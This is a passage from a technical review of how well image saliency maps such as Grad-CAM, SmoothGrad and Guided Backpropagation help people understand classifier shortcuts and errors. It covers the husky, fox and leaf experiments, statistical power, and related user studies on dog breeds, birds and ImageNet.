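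The control map addresses one objection to the 2016 study, that any extra picture might make people look harder. On the huskies, people who saw the control map did slightly worse than people who saw no map, so extra attention cannot explain the 34% gain from Grad-CAM. The husky result is probably the best evidence that maps themselves can help people learn a shortcut.

On the foxes, the group without maps was right about 60% of the time. This is a little better than guessing, so they had learned something from the classifier's answers. The Grad-CAM group was right only about 54% of the time.

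The methods also ranked in nearly the opposite order on the foxes and the huskies. Grad-CAM came first on the huskies and last on the foxes, and occlusion came second and second to last. The differences between methods on the foxes are small enough to be chance, so the reversal doesn't show that a clear map does the most harm when it directs people to a part of the picture that doesn't help them.

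### Why plain gradients did better on leaves

Plain gradients were among the best methods on the leaves and among the worst on the huskies, probably because the features that people needed to see differed in size.

Snow covers a large part of a photograph and has few edges, so a noisy gradient map may show it as scattered specks rather than one bright area. A participant then has to notice that the specks mark the background. Grad-CAM marks whole regions, which is enough to show that the classifier relies on the area around the animal.

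Leaves, by contrast, require a detailed map, because two leaves can have much the same outline and colour but differ in their veins or along their edges. A map with a value for each pixel can show these differences, while a coarse patch from Grad-CAM may cover much of the leaf, so people have to search it themselves.

SmoothGrad's results fit this account. It averages away some of the noise but keeps the fine resolution, and it did well on both tasks (1.20 and 1.13). The leaf results alone are weak evidence, though, because Grad-CAM was only 0.03 behind plain gradients there, a gap of about two percentage points in accuracy. The husky scores are further apart, at 1.34 and 1.06.

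This makes it hard to say that saliency maps in general reveal shortcuts. Grad-CAM might not have ranked first if the shortcut had been a thin scratch or a faint texture.

### Possible reasons for the fox result

Colin and colleagues examined three possible reasons why the maps had failed on the foxes.

One possibility was that the maps were unfaithful, which would make them of little help in predicting the classifier. The researchers plotted the methods' Utility against an automatic faithfulness score and found that the score was a poor guide to which maps helped people most.

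This makes unfaithfulness a less likely explanation but does not rule it out, because automatic tests of faithfulness are unreliable. All six methods might have been unfaithful to the fox classifier in a way that the score did not detect.

The researchers also measured the visual complexity of the maps, in case some were too complicated to read, but it did not explain the differences in Utility either. In the table, Grad-CAM did worst on the foxes even though its maps are smooth and simple. Colin and colleagues concluded that making maps more faithful or less complex was not a promising way to make them useful for such problems.

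They favoured the explanation that the marked regions looked too much alike. If the maps mark a fox's head for both "kit fox" and "red fox" predictions, a participant sees two similar heads and still doesn't know what separates them. With snow and grass, the marked regions look so different that their location is nearly enough to reveal the rule.

To measure the resemblance, they used LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity). It passes two images $u$ and $v$ through a neural network and compares the network's internal responses at each position. With $\hat{u}^l_{ij}$ for the normalised responses of layer $l$ at position $(i,j)$, the distance is

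$$d(u,v) = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{i,j} \left\| w_l \odot \left( \hat{u}^l_{ij} - \hat{v}^l_{ij} \right) \right\|^2$$

Here $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the height and width of the layer's grid, and $\odot$ multiplies the responses channel by channel. The weights $w_l$ come from experiments in which people judged which of two distorted image patches looked more like the original. A distance near zero means the images should look alike to a person. Comparing raw pixels would work less well, because moving a fox's ear slightly changes many pixels but hardly changes what people see.

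The researchers applied this measure to the regions each method marked in the two classes. Utility tended to be lower when the regions looked more alike. They took this as a sign that people need to know what the classifier detected in a region as well as where the region was.

### Eighteen points in three clusters

The correlation between similarity and Utility is much weaker evidence than it looks. It is based on 18 points, one for each of the six methods on each of the three tasks. All the points for a task come from the same two classes and the same classifier, and their Utility is measured against the same baseline group, which had no maps. The points therefore fall into three clusters, and differences between the clusters could account for most of the correlation.

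A standard formula estimates how many independent points such data are worth. If $\rho$ is the correlation between points in the same cluster, and each cluster has six points, then

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{18}{1 + (6-1)\rho}$$

The data would amount to 18 independent points with no correlation inside the clusters, 3.6 with $\rho = 0.8$, and 3 with $\rho = 1$. We don't know $\rho$, but it is probably high, because the fox scores all lie between 0.90 and 1.00 and the leaf scores between 1.05 and 1.13.

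A correlation of about 0.47 would be significant at the usual 5% level with 18 independent points, but with only three it would have to exceed 0.99. Chance alone would put the three tasks in the predicted order one time in six.

Any other difference between the three tasks could produce the correlation. For example, the participants' familiarity with the animals, the classifiers' training and the number of details in the photographs all changed along with the similarity of the marked regions.

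Comparisons within a task would be more informative. If similar regions are the problem, the methods whose marked regions look least alike should help the most on the foxes. But there are only six methods, and their fox scores are too close together for a reliable answer.

The correlation might also reflect the overall resemblance of the classes rather than anything about the maps. Kit foxes and red foxes look similar, so regions chosen at random from their bodies would probably have a low LPIPS distance too. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing the marked regions with random regions of the same size.

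The weights in LPIPS also come from judgements about distorted copies of the same patch. A person looking for the difference between two foxes is doing a different task, and might notice a small difference in the ears that hardly affects the overall LPIPS distance.

The explanation may still be right. It fits how attribution methods work, since a map adds up evidence at each position without recording which pattern supplied it. But its support comes mostly from this argument about how maps are computed, because the correlation adds little.

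### What 30 people per group can rule out

A non-significant result does not prove that maps have no effect. The more people's scores vary, the larger the effect the experiment could have missed.

A later study provides a rough estimate. Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VisionLogic*, adapted the same three-session procedure to test a new method for finding visual concepts. On their version of the fox task, 190 people took part, and their accuracy had a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points within each group. If the spread was the same in 2022, the standard error of the difference between two groups of 30 would be

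$$12.4 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{30}} \approx 3.2 \text{ points}$$

The margin of error is about twice that, or 6 points. Since people without maps were right about 60% of the time, this corresponds to roughly 0.1 in Utility, so the score of 1.00 for plain gradients is compatible with a true value between 0.9 and 1.1. A benefit would have to be about 9 points to have an 80% chance of being significant, and larger after correction for the number of methods. An improvement of 5 points could be worth having, but detecting it with the same probability would take nearly 100 people per group.

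Grad-CAM's score of 0.90, however, has an upper limit of about 1.0, so a benefit on the foxes close to the 34% it gave on the huskies is very unlikely. The comparison only requires showing that the effect is much smaller on the foxes than on the huskies, not that it is exactly zero.

Pooling all six methods also gives a stronger result. Their average Utility on the foxes was 0.95, about 3 points of accuracy below the group without maps. With 180 people who saw maps and 30 who didn't, the standard error falls to about 2.5 points, so the average method probably did not improve accuracy by more than about 2 points. This estimate still depends on only 30 people without maps. If they happened to be unusually good at the task, all six methods would look worse than they were.

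These figures are approximate. The true margins in 2022 were probably somewhat wider, because people in the later study did much better on the foxes, and scores near 60% usually vary more than scores near 85%. The experiment still gives fairly good evidence that the six maps did not help much on average with these foxes, but little evidence about whether a particular method helped slightly.

Plain gradients raised accuracy by about 4 points on the huskies and had no effect on the foxes, a gap that could easily be chance. The difference between shortcuts and confused classes is clear for Grad-CAM, and it appears for occlusion and SmoothGrad, but this experiment does not establish it for every kind of saliency map.

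### One pair of foxes

The statistics above indicate how far the result might apply to other participants given the same task. More participants would not show whether it applies to other classes, because the experiment tested only one pair of classes.

The fox task differed from the husky task in more than the type of error. The husky classifier followed a strong, simple rule, and people who learned it could predict almost every answer. Nobody has shown that the fox classifier followed such a rule. It may have combined many weak cues, such as fur colour, ear shape and background, with results that varied from picture to picture. If so, even a complete and accurate explanation might not let someone predict its mistakes after studying 15 photographs.

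If another explanation or form of training clearly improved predictions on the same foxes, it would be easier to conclude that the maps were at fault. Without such a positive control, it is unclear whether people lacked the right information or faced a nearly impossible task. Concept-based explanations, which show the visual patterns a classifier uses, are meant to supply what maps leave out, but they did not clearly help on the foxes either.

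In the later study by Geng and colleagues, people who saw no explanations were right 84% to 89% of the time on the foxes, compared with 59% to 62% in 2022. If half of the classifier's answers were wrong, people would have to know a good deal about its errors to score this highly. More likely, the new set contained fewer mistakes or more obvious ones. Either way, the task was very different with the same two species, so a result about kit foxes and red foxes depends on which photographs people see.

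The group without explanations again did best, averaging 86%, compared with 79% to 84% in the four groups that saw explanations. The overall difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.058). The study does not replicate the earlier result for maps, because none of the six attribution methods from 2022 was a main condition. It suggests, though, that extra pictures may sometimes distract people from what they could learn from the classifier's answers alone.

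Geng and colleagues also point out that an analysis of variance assumes that scores within each group roughly follow a bell curve, and they found no check of this in earlier work that used the procedure. In their own data, many people scored close to 100%, which made the distributions lopsided, so Geng and colleagues used tests that do not need the assumption. This is less of a worry for the 2022 fox scores, which were far from the upper limit. A different test would also be unlikely to show a benefit when six scores were at or below 1.

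*Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis that builds on the experiment, considers two hypotheses for why maps may fail. The first, which the 2022 paper argued for, is that maps show only which parts of an image influence a model. The second is that the model itself is at fault, because it uses strategies that do not match human reasoning. If the second is right, a person could know exactly which patch mattered and what pattern it contained, yet not recognise that pattern as a reason to call the animal a red fox.

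Fel explored this by training models to imitate human explanations as well as to give the right labels. The models became more accurate and their strategies became more like those of people, which shows that changing how a model reaches its answers need not make it less accurate. To test the hypothesis about foxes, though, researchers would need to show people maps from such a model and from an ordinary one, and see whether people predicted the first model's mistakes better.

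The two hypotheses can both be partly true, but one implies a need for better explanations and the other for models that are easier to explain. The 2022 experiment cannot distinguish between the hypotheses because it used only one classifier for the foxes.

### Leaves that people could not classify

The leaves fit least well into a simple division between easy shortcuts and hard confusions. Untrained people could not tell the two kinds of leaf apart, and the important features were on the leaf itself, so a map could not reveal the answer by highlighting the background. Maps still helped, with scores of up to 1.13.

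This result counts against the idea that maps help only when the evidence is in an irrelevant part of the picture. It also shows that maps can be useful even when people find the task hard. Someone may be unable to name a leaf simply because they have never learned where to look. If the classifier relies on a visible detail, such as the pattern along the leaf's edge, a map can show them where it is, and they can compare it across the training images. The map only needs to show the location, because the person can see the detail once they look there.

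The same could happen with foxes if one clear feature separated the classifier's answers. A map that marked the ears might prompt a participant to notice that the classifier's answer was "kit fox" whenever the ears were large. This did not happen, which suggests that either the relevant difference was hard to see in the marked regions or no single difference was enough. The explanation based on similarity predicts failure in the first case but not necessarily in the second.

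Other differences between the two tasks make the comparison less certain. Participants had little reason to start with an opinion about the leaves, so they could concentrate on what the classifier did. Many people have some idea of what a red fox looks like, and they had to set that idea aside whenever the classifier was wrong. The researchers had also chosen the fox photographs so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. In the leaf task, participants mainly had to learn how a classifier separates two unfamiliar classes, which may be easier than predicting when it will fail to separate them.

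A fairer test would vary these things one at a time. For example, researchers could use a single classifier that sorts many kinds of leaf, choose some pairs that it often confuses and some that it rarely confuses, and keep the share of wrong answers the same for both groups. If maps helped only with the rarely confused pairs, unfamiliarity and differences between models could no longer explain the result.

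The leaf result still needs repeating. Geng and colleagues replaced the leaves with otters and beavers because the leaf dataset was no longer available. People without explanations were right 89% of the time on that task, so the highest possible Utility was only about 1.12, which left little room for any explanation to help. People can usually tell otters from beavers without learning a new strategy from a classifier.

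## Why the location of evidence does not separate similar classes

Maps helped people with the leaves but not with the foxes, although in both tasks the useful evidence was presumably on the object itself. Colin and colleagues attribute this to maps showing where a classifier found its evidence but not what it found there. A small calculation with Grad-CAM shows that even a perfectly accurate map can have this limitation.

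### A worked example with invented numbers

The example builds on a remark by Colin and colleagues that knowing a model uses an animal's ears doesn't reveal whether it responds to pointed or round ears, or to ears with a narrow or broad base.

Suppose that only two channels in a fox classifier's last convolutional layer matter. One responds to narrow ears and the other to broad ears, both at the same grid position, over the fox's ear. With invented numbers, suppose Grad-CAM gives the narrow-ear channel a weight of 0.5 and the broad-ear channel 0.1 for the class "red fox". For "kit fox", the weights are reversed.

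| Photograph | Narrow-ear channel | Broad-ear channel | Map for "red fox" at the ear | Map for "kit fox" at the ear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical red fox | 4 | 1 | 0.5 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.1 | 0.1 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Typical kit fox | 1 | 4 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.9 | 0.1 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.1 |
| Kit fox seen from the side | 3 | 2 | 0.5 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.7 | 0.1 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.3 |

People usually see the map for the class the model chose. Because that map sums over the channels, it has the same value at the ear, 2.1, for both typical foxes, even though the classifier relied on opposite features.

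In the third photograph, the classifier mistakes a kit fox for a red fox because the ear looks narrow from the side. The map for "red fox" is bright at the ear, as it was when the classifier was right.

Software usually scales each map to its own maximum before displaying it, so the maps for two classes can look alike even when their values differ. For the typical red fox, the value at the ear is 2.1 for "red fox" and 0.9 for "kit fox", but the ear has full brightness in both scaled maps.

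Scaling can even create a misleading difference. Suppose the fox's body adds 0.5 to both maps. After scaling, the body's brightness is 0.24 in the "red fox" map and 0.56 in the "kit fox" map. A viewer might conclude that the body favours "kit fox", when it supports both classes equally.

Subtracting the unscaled maps avoids this problem because the body cancels out and 1.2 remains at the ear. In a network such as ResNet50, which averages each channel over the whole picture before computing the logits, the values in an unclipped Grad-CAM map add up to the logit, apart from a constant. If those constants are equal, the red fox logit is 1.2 higher, so the probabilities are about 77% for "red fox" and 23% for "kit fox". For the kit fox seen from the side, the difference is 0.4 and the probabilities are about 60% and 40%.

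Subtracting one map from the other shows that the model used the ear to choose between the two classes, which neither map shows alone. It still doesn't show that the width of the ear mattered. Contrastive methods, which explain why a model chose one class rather than another, have the same limitation if they show only locations.

A viewer can also look at the ear in the photograph. Looking at the photograph was probably enough with the leaves. But each position in ResNet50's last layer corresponds to a block of 32 × 32 pixels in a standard 224 × 224 input, and such a block could contain the ear's outline, its fur, a dark edge and some background. The map narrows the search to the ear but doesn't show which of these features the model used.

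### Why snow is easier

Suppose a wolf classifier has a channel for snow. The channel has a value of 4 in the lower corner of a photograph, and its weight for "wolf" is 0.5, so the map shows 2.0 there. The map again doesn't show which channel was responsible, but the corner contains little except snow.

Bayes' rule makes the difference between the examples precise. If $h_1$ and $h_2$ are two possible accounts of what the classifier uses, and $M$ is the map, then

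$$\frac{P(h_1 \mid M)}{P(h_2 \mid M)} = \frac{P(M \mid h_1)}{P(M \mid h_2)} \times \frac{P(h_1)}{P(h_2)}$$

Let $h_1$ be "the model uses the snow" and $h_2$ be "the model uses the animal", and suppose a viewer initially finds them equally likely. If a map with a bright background is nine times as likely under $h_1$ as under $h_2$, seeing one moves the odds to nine to one in favour of $h_1$. If the two hypotheses are instead that the model uses the width of the ear and that it uses the colour of the ear's fur, both predict a bright ear. The likelihood ratio is then about 1, so the map barely changes the viewer's opinion.

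The ratio for snow is also lower if maps tend to highlight the background anyway. In *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, Somani and Prasad compared the maps of a ResNet50 classifier with outlines of the objects. Some maps of birds highlighted perches or foliage, which may mean that the classifier really relied on the surroundings. But Grad-CAM's highlighting also occasionally spread into the background, and in many LIME and SHAP maps, at least 30% of the highlighted area was outside the object. A little highlighting beside the animal is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut.

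### The husky and the flute

Two classes can have nearly the same saliency map for an image even if they look nothing alike. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) shows a photograph of a Siberian husky with two maps, one of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and one of the evidence for "transverse flute". Both highlight essentially the same parts of the dog. The maps may correctly show which parts of the image the network used, but they don't explain why a dog's face counts as evidence for a flute.

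Rudin also objects to showing only the map for the correct class. A bright patch on a husky's face looks like a good reason to label the image "husky", so a reader who never sees the map for "flute" may trust both the method and the classifier. The maps for the correct class could look this sensible even if the classifier were always wrong.

A single picture doesn't show how often this happens, and this one has several possible explanations. The same part of the dog may affect both logits through different channels, as in the fox example. Scaling may have made tiny evidence for "flute" look strong. Or the method may produce almost the same map whichever class it is applied to. Rudin suggests something like the last explanation, because saliency maps tend to highlight edges.

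### Methods that barely depend on the class

For some methods, the last explanation is correct. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) computed maps for a photograph of a tabby cat, using the logit of the predicted class and then the logits of randomly chosen classes. Plain gradient maps changed greatly with the class. The maps hardly changed for Guided Backpropagation or for DeconvNet, an older method that also discards negative values on the way back through the network.

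They then took 10,000 ImageNet pictures, chose two classes at random for each, and measured the distance between the two classes' maps. The average distance was much larger for plain gradients than for the other two methods. They also altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that it looked the same, but the network labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, while the Guided Backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

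Their explanation is that Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image. The simplest case is a network with one convolutional layer and random weights. For class $k$, the map is proportional to

$$\sum_{j} D_j^\top \sum_{i} \max(V_{ij,k},\, 0)\; w_i\; \mathbb{1}\big[w_i^\top y_j > 0\big]$$

Here $y_j$ is a patch of the image, $w_i$ is a filter, and $D_j^\top$ puts the result back at the patch's position in the image. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the filter responds to the patch and 0 otherwise. Only $V_{ij,k}$, the weight that connects the filter's response to the logit, depends on the class.

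The filters that respond to a patch resemble it on average, so their sum looks roughly like the patch. Guided Backpropagation removes the negative weights, so the filters don't cancel one another. With many filters, the remaining weights average about the same for every class, so each class's map becomes an approximate copy of the image. A plain gradient keeps the negative weights, which differ between classes.

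Nie and colleagues thank Leon Sixt for finding an error in their proof of this result. But the comparison on 10,000 pictures does not depend on the proof, and Sixt's later work agrees with their findings on Guided Backpropagation.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) kept the class fixed and replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, starting at the top layer and working down. The top layer turns shared features into separate class scores, so a map that explains a class should change once those weights are random. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed this test, but Guided Backpropagation failed.

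Guided Grad-CAM, the combined method that Selvaraju and colleagues used to bring out the stripes, ears and eyes of the "tiger cat", also failed. The fine detail in its pictures comes from Guided Backpropagation. Crisp stripes may therefore appear simply because the cat has them, so they are poor evidence that the network used them to recognise a tiger cat.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticises the use of this test to evaluate explanations. But randomisation isn't the only evidence that Guided Backpropagation ignores the class, because Nie and colleagues compared classes directly in a trained network.

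Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found the same weakness in more methods, including a version of LRP that passes back only positive contributions. They used this version to explain the classes "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" for one photograph. After they scaled both maps to between 0 and 1, the L1 distance between them was only 0.000371.

This happens because this version of LRP repeatedly mixes the importance values, multiplying them at each layer by a matrix with no negative entries. For example, a network might have two neurons per layer, with each neuron passing 60% of its importance to the neuron directly below and 40% to the other. One class starts with all its importance on the left neuron, and another starts with all of it on the right.

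| Layers passed | Class that starts on the left | Class that starts on the right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) |
| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) |

After three layers, the two classes are almost indistinguishable. In general, under some conditions, the product of many such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, $C = c\gamma^\top$. For any starting vector $v$, the result is then

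$$Cv = (\gamma^\top v)\, c$$

The class affects only the number $\gamma^\top v$, which scaling removes. Negative values can prevent this convergence. Among the methods with modified backpropagation rules, only DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative contributions influence each other, passed the tests by Sixt and colleagues. The basic LRP rule also avoids the problem, because in ordinary ReLU networks it amounts to Gradient × Input.

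The six methods that Colin and colleagues tested all depend on the class, because they use either the true gradient or the network's response to altered images. Insensitivity to the class therefore doesn't explain the fox result. However, the maps these methods produce for different classes may be hard to tell apart. In the randomisation tests by Adebayo and colleagues in 2018, for example, Integrated Gradients maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of the network had random weights, because the method multiplies gradients by pixel values. A method must at least respond to the class, but the fox example shows why that may not be enough.

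### When location is enough

Location alone can expose a faulty rule if the feature is visible, separate from the object, easy to name, and known to be irrelevant to the task. The table applies these conditions to some features that classifiers have used or might use. The entries are judgements rather than measurements.

| Feature | Visible? | Separate from the object? | Easy to name? | Known to be irrelevant? |
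|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow behind a wolf | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Source tag on a horse photograph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blurred background | Hardly | Yes | Once noticed | Yes |
| Fur colour of a cat or dog | Yes | No | Yes | Depends on the task |
| Texture of an animal's coat | Often | No | Not always | Depends on the task |
| Shape of a fox's ear | Yes | No | Not always | No |

Each condition affects a different part of the viewer's reasoning. If a feature is invisible, viewers can't see it in the highlighted area. If it is on the object, it shares its location with legitimate evidence. Viewers who can't name the feature will struggle to recognise it in the next picture. If they don't know that it is irrelevant, they have no reason to object to it.

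Even a map that clearly highlights something irrelevant may not change people's decisions, as the trial with clinicians suggests.

Fur colour and coat texture can be shortcuts, but they fail the conditions for much the same reason as the fox's ear. Suppose one classifier recognises dogs mainly by dark fur and another mainly by the shape of the muzzle. In a photograph of a dark dog, the "dark fur" and "muzzle" channels both have a value of 4 at the head. The fur classifier gives them weights of 0.5 and 0.1, and the muzzle classifier gives them 0.1 and 0.5. Both maps show 2.4 at the head, so a reader can't tell from them which classifier uses the shortcut.

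Changing the picture could distinguish the two classifiers. If someone recolours the dog so that the "dark fur" channel falls to 0 and the "muzzle" channel stays at 4, the value at the head falls to 0.4 for the classifier with the shortcut but only to 2.0 for the sound one.

Some confusions between similar classes, however, should be easy to explain by location. If most of the kit foxes in the training data stood on sand and most of the red foxes on grass, a classifier might label a kit fox on grass as a red fox. An accurate map would highlight the grass, and a viewer could understand the mistake without comparing the animals. Colin and colleagues acknowledge this overlap between their tasks, since bias is one reason a classifier can fail.

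## Judging a model's errors on dog breeds, bird species and ImageNet objects

Colin and colleagues tested only one pair of classes, both foxes, but three other groups tested people on errors from a much wider range of classes. Their results mostly agree with the fox result. Saliency maps gave people little help with look-alike classes and sometimes made them less accurate. However, the experiments measured different abilities, and none directly tested whether people understood why a model had confused two classes.

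### Detecting, predicting and explaining an error

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a kit fox "red fox". A person might want to detect the error (tell whether the label is wrong), predict it (tell which class the classifier chose) or explain it (tell why the classifier chose that class).

Detecting a classifier's error and predicting which wrong label it gave are separate tasks, and a person can do either without understanding the classifier. A zoologist who recognises a kit fox in an image can tell that the classifier mislabelled it, but learns nothing about the classifier. Someone told only that the classifier got a kit fox wrong might predict "red fox" because the two animals look alike.

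People may also understand a classifier's errors without being able to detect or predict them. Someone might know that a classifier calls a dog a Gordon setter because of the tan marks above its eyes, but not know that other breeds have the same marks. They could explain the label but not tell whether it was wrong. Someone who knows that a fox classifier relies on ear width might still misjudge the width in a new photograph and so mispredict the classifier's label. Since understanding errors should usually help people detect or predict them, failing to do so is some evidence that people don't understand the errors, but it isn't conclusive.

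*How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (Shen and Huang, 2020) tested prediction. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested detection, and *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested both.

### Guessing the wrong label

Shen and Huang showed crowd workers an ImageNet photograph with its correct label and told them an algorithm had misclassified it. The workers had to pick the label the algorithm had predicted from five options. In one condition they also saw five saliency maps of the photograph. One map came from Grad-CAM, one from SmoothGrad, and three from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the part of an image that best preserves the classifier's output.

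In the first experiment, workers were right 73% of the time with maps and 81% without them, but the two conditions used different photographs. The model had confused look-alike classes in 47 of the 100 photographs without maps, compared with 28 of the 100 with maps, and these errors were the easiest to guess without a map. If both conditions had contained the same mix of errors, the gap would have been between 6 and 10 points, depending on the mix.

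The second experiment fixed this by using the same 200 photographs in both conditions, with separate workers. Accuracy was 63% with maps and 73% without. Shen and Huang had also sorted the errors by hand according to their probable cause:

| Probable cause of the error | Photographs | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model used only part of the object | 44 | 52% | 57% |
| The model chose another object in the picture | 20 | 71% | 74% |
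| The two classes look alike | 112 | 84% | 66% |
| The model relied on the background or scene | 18 | 59% | 41% |
| The "correct" label may itself be wrong | 6 | 77% | 67% |

Only the drops for look-alike classes and for backgrounds were statistically significant. The look-alike photographs account for about 95% of the overall net loss.

The answer options make this task rather different from the fox one, though it seems to extend that result to many more classes. The options were the algorithm's answer and others drawn at random from ImageNet's 1,000 labels. For a kit fox, they might have been "red fox", "teapot", "canoe", "violin" and "bakery". Anyone could choose "red fox" without knowing how the classifier worked, which is probably why workers without maps did so well. The maps may have distracted the other workers from the whole animal. A harder test would offer "red fox", "grey fox"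 and "coyote" as options.

The result for backgrounds fits poorly with the claim that maps reveal shortcuts. In one example, the classifier labelled a bathroom "shower curtain" although the picture contained no curtain. A person may think of a shower curtain just from looking at the room, so a map that highlights the rest of the room may add little. Workers also judged each error on its own, whereas people in the husky experiment could compare several maps and look for a pattern. There were only 18 background errors, although accuracy on such errors was also lower with maps in the first experiment.

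Shen and Huang acknowledge that showing five maps together may have made each of them less useful. Also, only 42 workers supplied the 1,000 answers with maps, or about 24 each. The statistical test compared photographs and didn't allow for differences between workers, so a few careless people could have affected the result.

### Accepting or rejecting a label

Nguyen and colleagues asked people whether a classifier's label was right. They tested 161 people on ImageNet and 159 on Stanford Dogs, a set of 120 breeds. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the classifier's confidence. One group saw nothing else, and the others also saw one of the following:

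- a Grad-CAM map
- an Extremal Perturbation map
- a control map of whatever stands out in the photograph, from a network that ignores the classifier
- the three nearest training examples from the class the classifier had chosen

To find the nearest examples, the researchers compared the classifier's internal responses. If $\phi(x)$ is the output of the last convolutional layer for image $x$, the distance between two images is

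$$d(x,x') = \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert_2$$

The examples always come from the predicted class, so a person has reason to doubt the label if the examples look unlike the photograph. For instance, when the classifier misclassified a bee-eater as a lorikeet, the nearest lorikeets had a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked.

Each person answered 30 questions that counted towards the results. The classifier had labelled a third of the images correctly and another third incorrectly. The rest were adversarial images, photographs that the researchers had altered very slightly to make the classifier mislabel them. Someone who rejected every label would therefore have scored about 67%.

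| Shown with the confidence score | ImageNet | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Control map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Nearest examples | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people shown the nearest examples did significantly better than those shown Grad-CAM or the control map. On the dog images, people shown the nearest examples or Extremal Perturbation did significantly worse than those shown only the confidence score. On both sets, people shown Grad-CAM did about as well as those shown the control map, so any information it gave about the classifier didn't help them judge the label.

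The nearest examples also did better in a small test with 11 machine-learning researchers, which used only ImageNet. The six who saw the nearest examples averaged 76.7%, and the five who saw Grad-CAM averaged 68.0%.

### Why the best method on dogs depends on the mix of images

With the dogs, the explanations mostly changed how readily people agreed with the classifier. This table covers only the unaltered dog photographs:

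| Shown with the confidence score | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.1% | 41.7% | 58.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 77.9% | 39.5% | 58.7% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 79.0% | 32.5% | 55.8% |
| Control map | 71.2% | 46.2% | 58.7% |
| Nearest examples | 79.6% | 33.0% | 56.3% |

People who saw the nearest examples accepted more right labels but also more wrong ones. Whether this raises accuracy depends on how often the classifier is right. If $q$ is the share of right labels, $A$ the share of those that people accept, and $R$ the share of wrong labels that they reject, then

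$$\text{accuracy} = qA + (1-q)R$$

With the figures in the table, the nearest examples beat the confidence score alone only if $q$ is above about 0.66. In the full experiment it was about a third. Over the original dog photographs it was about 77%, and when Nguyen and colleagues reweighted their results to match that set, the nearest examples came out best, at 82.9%. (The 0.66 is rough, because it ignores how much easier some photographs were than others.)

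A rule that accepted any label with at least 50% confidence would have scored 81.1% on the original dog photographs. People who saw only the confidence score, or the score and a map, did worse. In ordinary use, the nearest examples might therefore make people more accurate overall but also make them miss more errors.

The researchers suggest that the nearest examples were less useful for dogs because they often showed a breed that looked almost identical to the correct one. When the classifier called a Bernese mountain dog a Gordon setter, most people couldn't tell from pictures of Gordon setters that the label was wrong. The maps marked a broad part of the body but didn't pick out a feature that would show which breed it was.

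People found confident errors especially hard to catch. When the classifier predicted the wrong breed with at least 80% confidence, people rejected the label 26% of the time with the confidence score alone, 20% with Grad-CAM and 19% with the nearest examples.

All of these figures concern detection, which requires people to know something about dogs as well as the classifier. Müller, Thoß and colleagues argue in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* that classifying a fully visible picture may not be the best way to test maps, since maps might help with only some tasks. In her review, Müller found that maps usually helped people judge the image only when the model was right, and judge the model only when it was wrong.

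### HIVE's agreement task

HIVE (Human Interpretability of Visual Explanations) is a set of tasks for comparing different kinds of explanation. Kim and colleagues ran 19 studies with 50 crowd workers each, using ImageNet and photographs of 200 bird species. Most of the tasks left out the class names so that people would have to rely on the explanations rather than their own knowledge.

Besides Grad-CAM, they tested three classifiers designed to be easier to interpret. BagNet adds up evidence from small patches and shows it as a heatmap. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of the picture to prototypes, which are patches from training photographs.

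In the agreement task, people saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. The table shows how often they judged it correct.

| Explanation and pictures | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% |
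| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% |

When people saw Grad-CAM explanations for birds, they believed wrong predictions almost as often as right ones. This gap was larger on ImageNet, where the classes are usually less alike, but with BagNet it was larger on birds. It is therefore hard to say that the similarity of the classes caused the difference.

Kim and colleagues attribute people's trust in wrong predictions to confirmation bias. Their study had no group without explanations, because people who saw neither an explanation nor a class name would have had nothing to judge. The results therefore show that people often believed wrong predictions when they had an explanation, but not that the explanation caused the belief. People may tend to assume that a model is right even without one.

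### Four maps of the same bird

The distinction task reduces this problem by showing four predictions for one photograph, each with its own explanation. People chose the prediction they thought was correct, and random guessing would be right 25% of the time. With Grad-CAM explanations for bird photographs, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the model was right, but only 26.4% when it was wrong.

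The researchers also asked participants which of the four classes the *model* had chosen. When the model was wrong about a bird, people shown Grad-CAM maps identified its choice 53.6% of the time, well above chance. This is probably the best evidence in these studies that maps can help people predict an error between similar classes.

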